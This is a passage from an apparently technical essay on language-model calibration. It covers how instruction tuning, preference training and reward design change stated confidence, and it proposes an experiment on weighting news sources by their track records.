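Whether repetition reduced hallucination depended on when it happened, and the best timing differed between models. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most current language models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any of the models. That last result isn't encouraging, because a source weight normally applies throughout training. Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random from text that was all true. Their results show that extra weight can reduce false statements while worsening calibration, but not what happens when the extra weight goes to better sources.

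### What later training does to calibration

Later training can greatly change the calibration a model gets from pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but increased the calibration error from 6 points to 19. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised the error to 22.

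Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. With the chat format, the calibration error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the largest Llama model, and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma model. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

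The type of training that follows pretraining seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version fine-tuned on example answers, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated. A version then trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers became clearly miscalibrated.

Fine-tuning on example answers may also do some harm to calibration. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce random answers in given proportions. Instruction-tuned models did this worse than their pretrained versions in all three families tested, including one whose developer describes only fine-tuning on examples. This task isn't the same as calibration, but both depend on the model's probabilities keeping their meaning.

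Rewarding a model only for being right also encourages overconfidence, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this reward with one that subtracts a Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

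The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. A log penalty wouldn't work here because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other question sets.

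| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Average calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward lowered the model's calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.37, which is also the share of questions it got wrong. The model must have stated a confidence of nearly 100% almost every time, so its calibration error fell only because it gave more right answers. Source weights could lower a model's calibration error in the same way, without making its confidence any more informative.

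Some forecasting models contain better-calibrated information than their stated confidence reflects. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. A probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether each forecast would prove right had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

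The probe was no better than the stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong forecast, both ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from being trained on outcomes, and rescaling the stated confidence with the same outcomes might have achieved something similar. In a separate test on mathematics, rescaled confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe for one model.

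Later training can also improve calibration with the right reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training with any of several proper scoring rules lowered both the Brier score and calibration error on 965 new questions, and the log score gave the lowest calibration error. This agrees with the gain Turtel and colleagues got from training on resolved news questions. Chandak and colleagues found that the benefit of forecasting training carried over to popular benchmarks on other subjects.

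These changes are often larger than the effect of source weights on calibration in the example of the two papers. A developer who mainly wants well-calibrated probabilities should therefore start with later training. Source weights would be worth using only if they improved discrimination, because later training on outcomes can rescale a model's confidence but can't easily supply knowledge the model never acquired.

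### The missing experiment

Six small models would be enough for a first test. The developer would train each of the three versions from the walk-forward test, with equal, track-record and shuffled weights, once with source tags and once without. Everything else would stay the same, including the model's size, the articles available and the amount of training. Judging by the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, models of about a billion parameters should be large enough for measuring calibration.

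The developer would also follow the other rules of that test, but should add claims that newspapers printed before the cutoff and that nobody could check until after it, alongside the new claims made after the cutoff. The models would have trained on those earlier articles without seeing the outcomes.

For each claim, the developer would ask a yes-or-no question without naming a source, and compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". A few worked examples in the prompt would help the untuned models answer in the right form. The developer should report miscalibration and discrimination separately for each topic, and for claims on which the sources agreed and those on which they disagreed. If the example of the two papers is a good guide, weights based on track records will improve discrimination on disputed claims but leave the models overconfident on agreed ones.

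The developer could then include the third approach by giving all six models the same short training on questions settled soon after the cutoff and testing them again on questions settled later.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Without tags, track-record weights beat both equal and shuffled weights | Source weighting |
| With equal weights, tags do as well as track-record weights, even though the question names no source | Source tags |
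| Track-record weights still help when the models also have tags | Using weights and tags together |
| Outcome training improves all six models and removes most of the differences between them | Training on outcomes |
| Track-record weights do no better than shuffled ones | Leaving the sources at equal weight |

The effect of source weighting could differ between topics. If it improved forecasts about politics but worsened those about engineering, that would be a reason to set weights separately for each topic, and to use equal weights where track records are short. If weighting improved only the calibration part of the Brier score, a developer could probably get the same benefit more easily by rescaling the probabilities of a model trained with equal weights.

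Measuring calibration takes many claims. With 1,000 claims spread evenly over ten levels of probability, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 3 percentage points by chance. With 10,000 claims, this would fall to about 1 point. The developer should also retrain at least one of the six models from a different random starting point. Two runs with identical source weights will differ slightly, and a benefit smaller than that difference could be due to chance.
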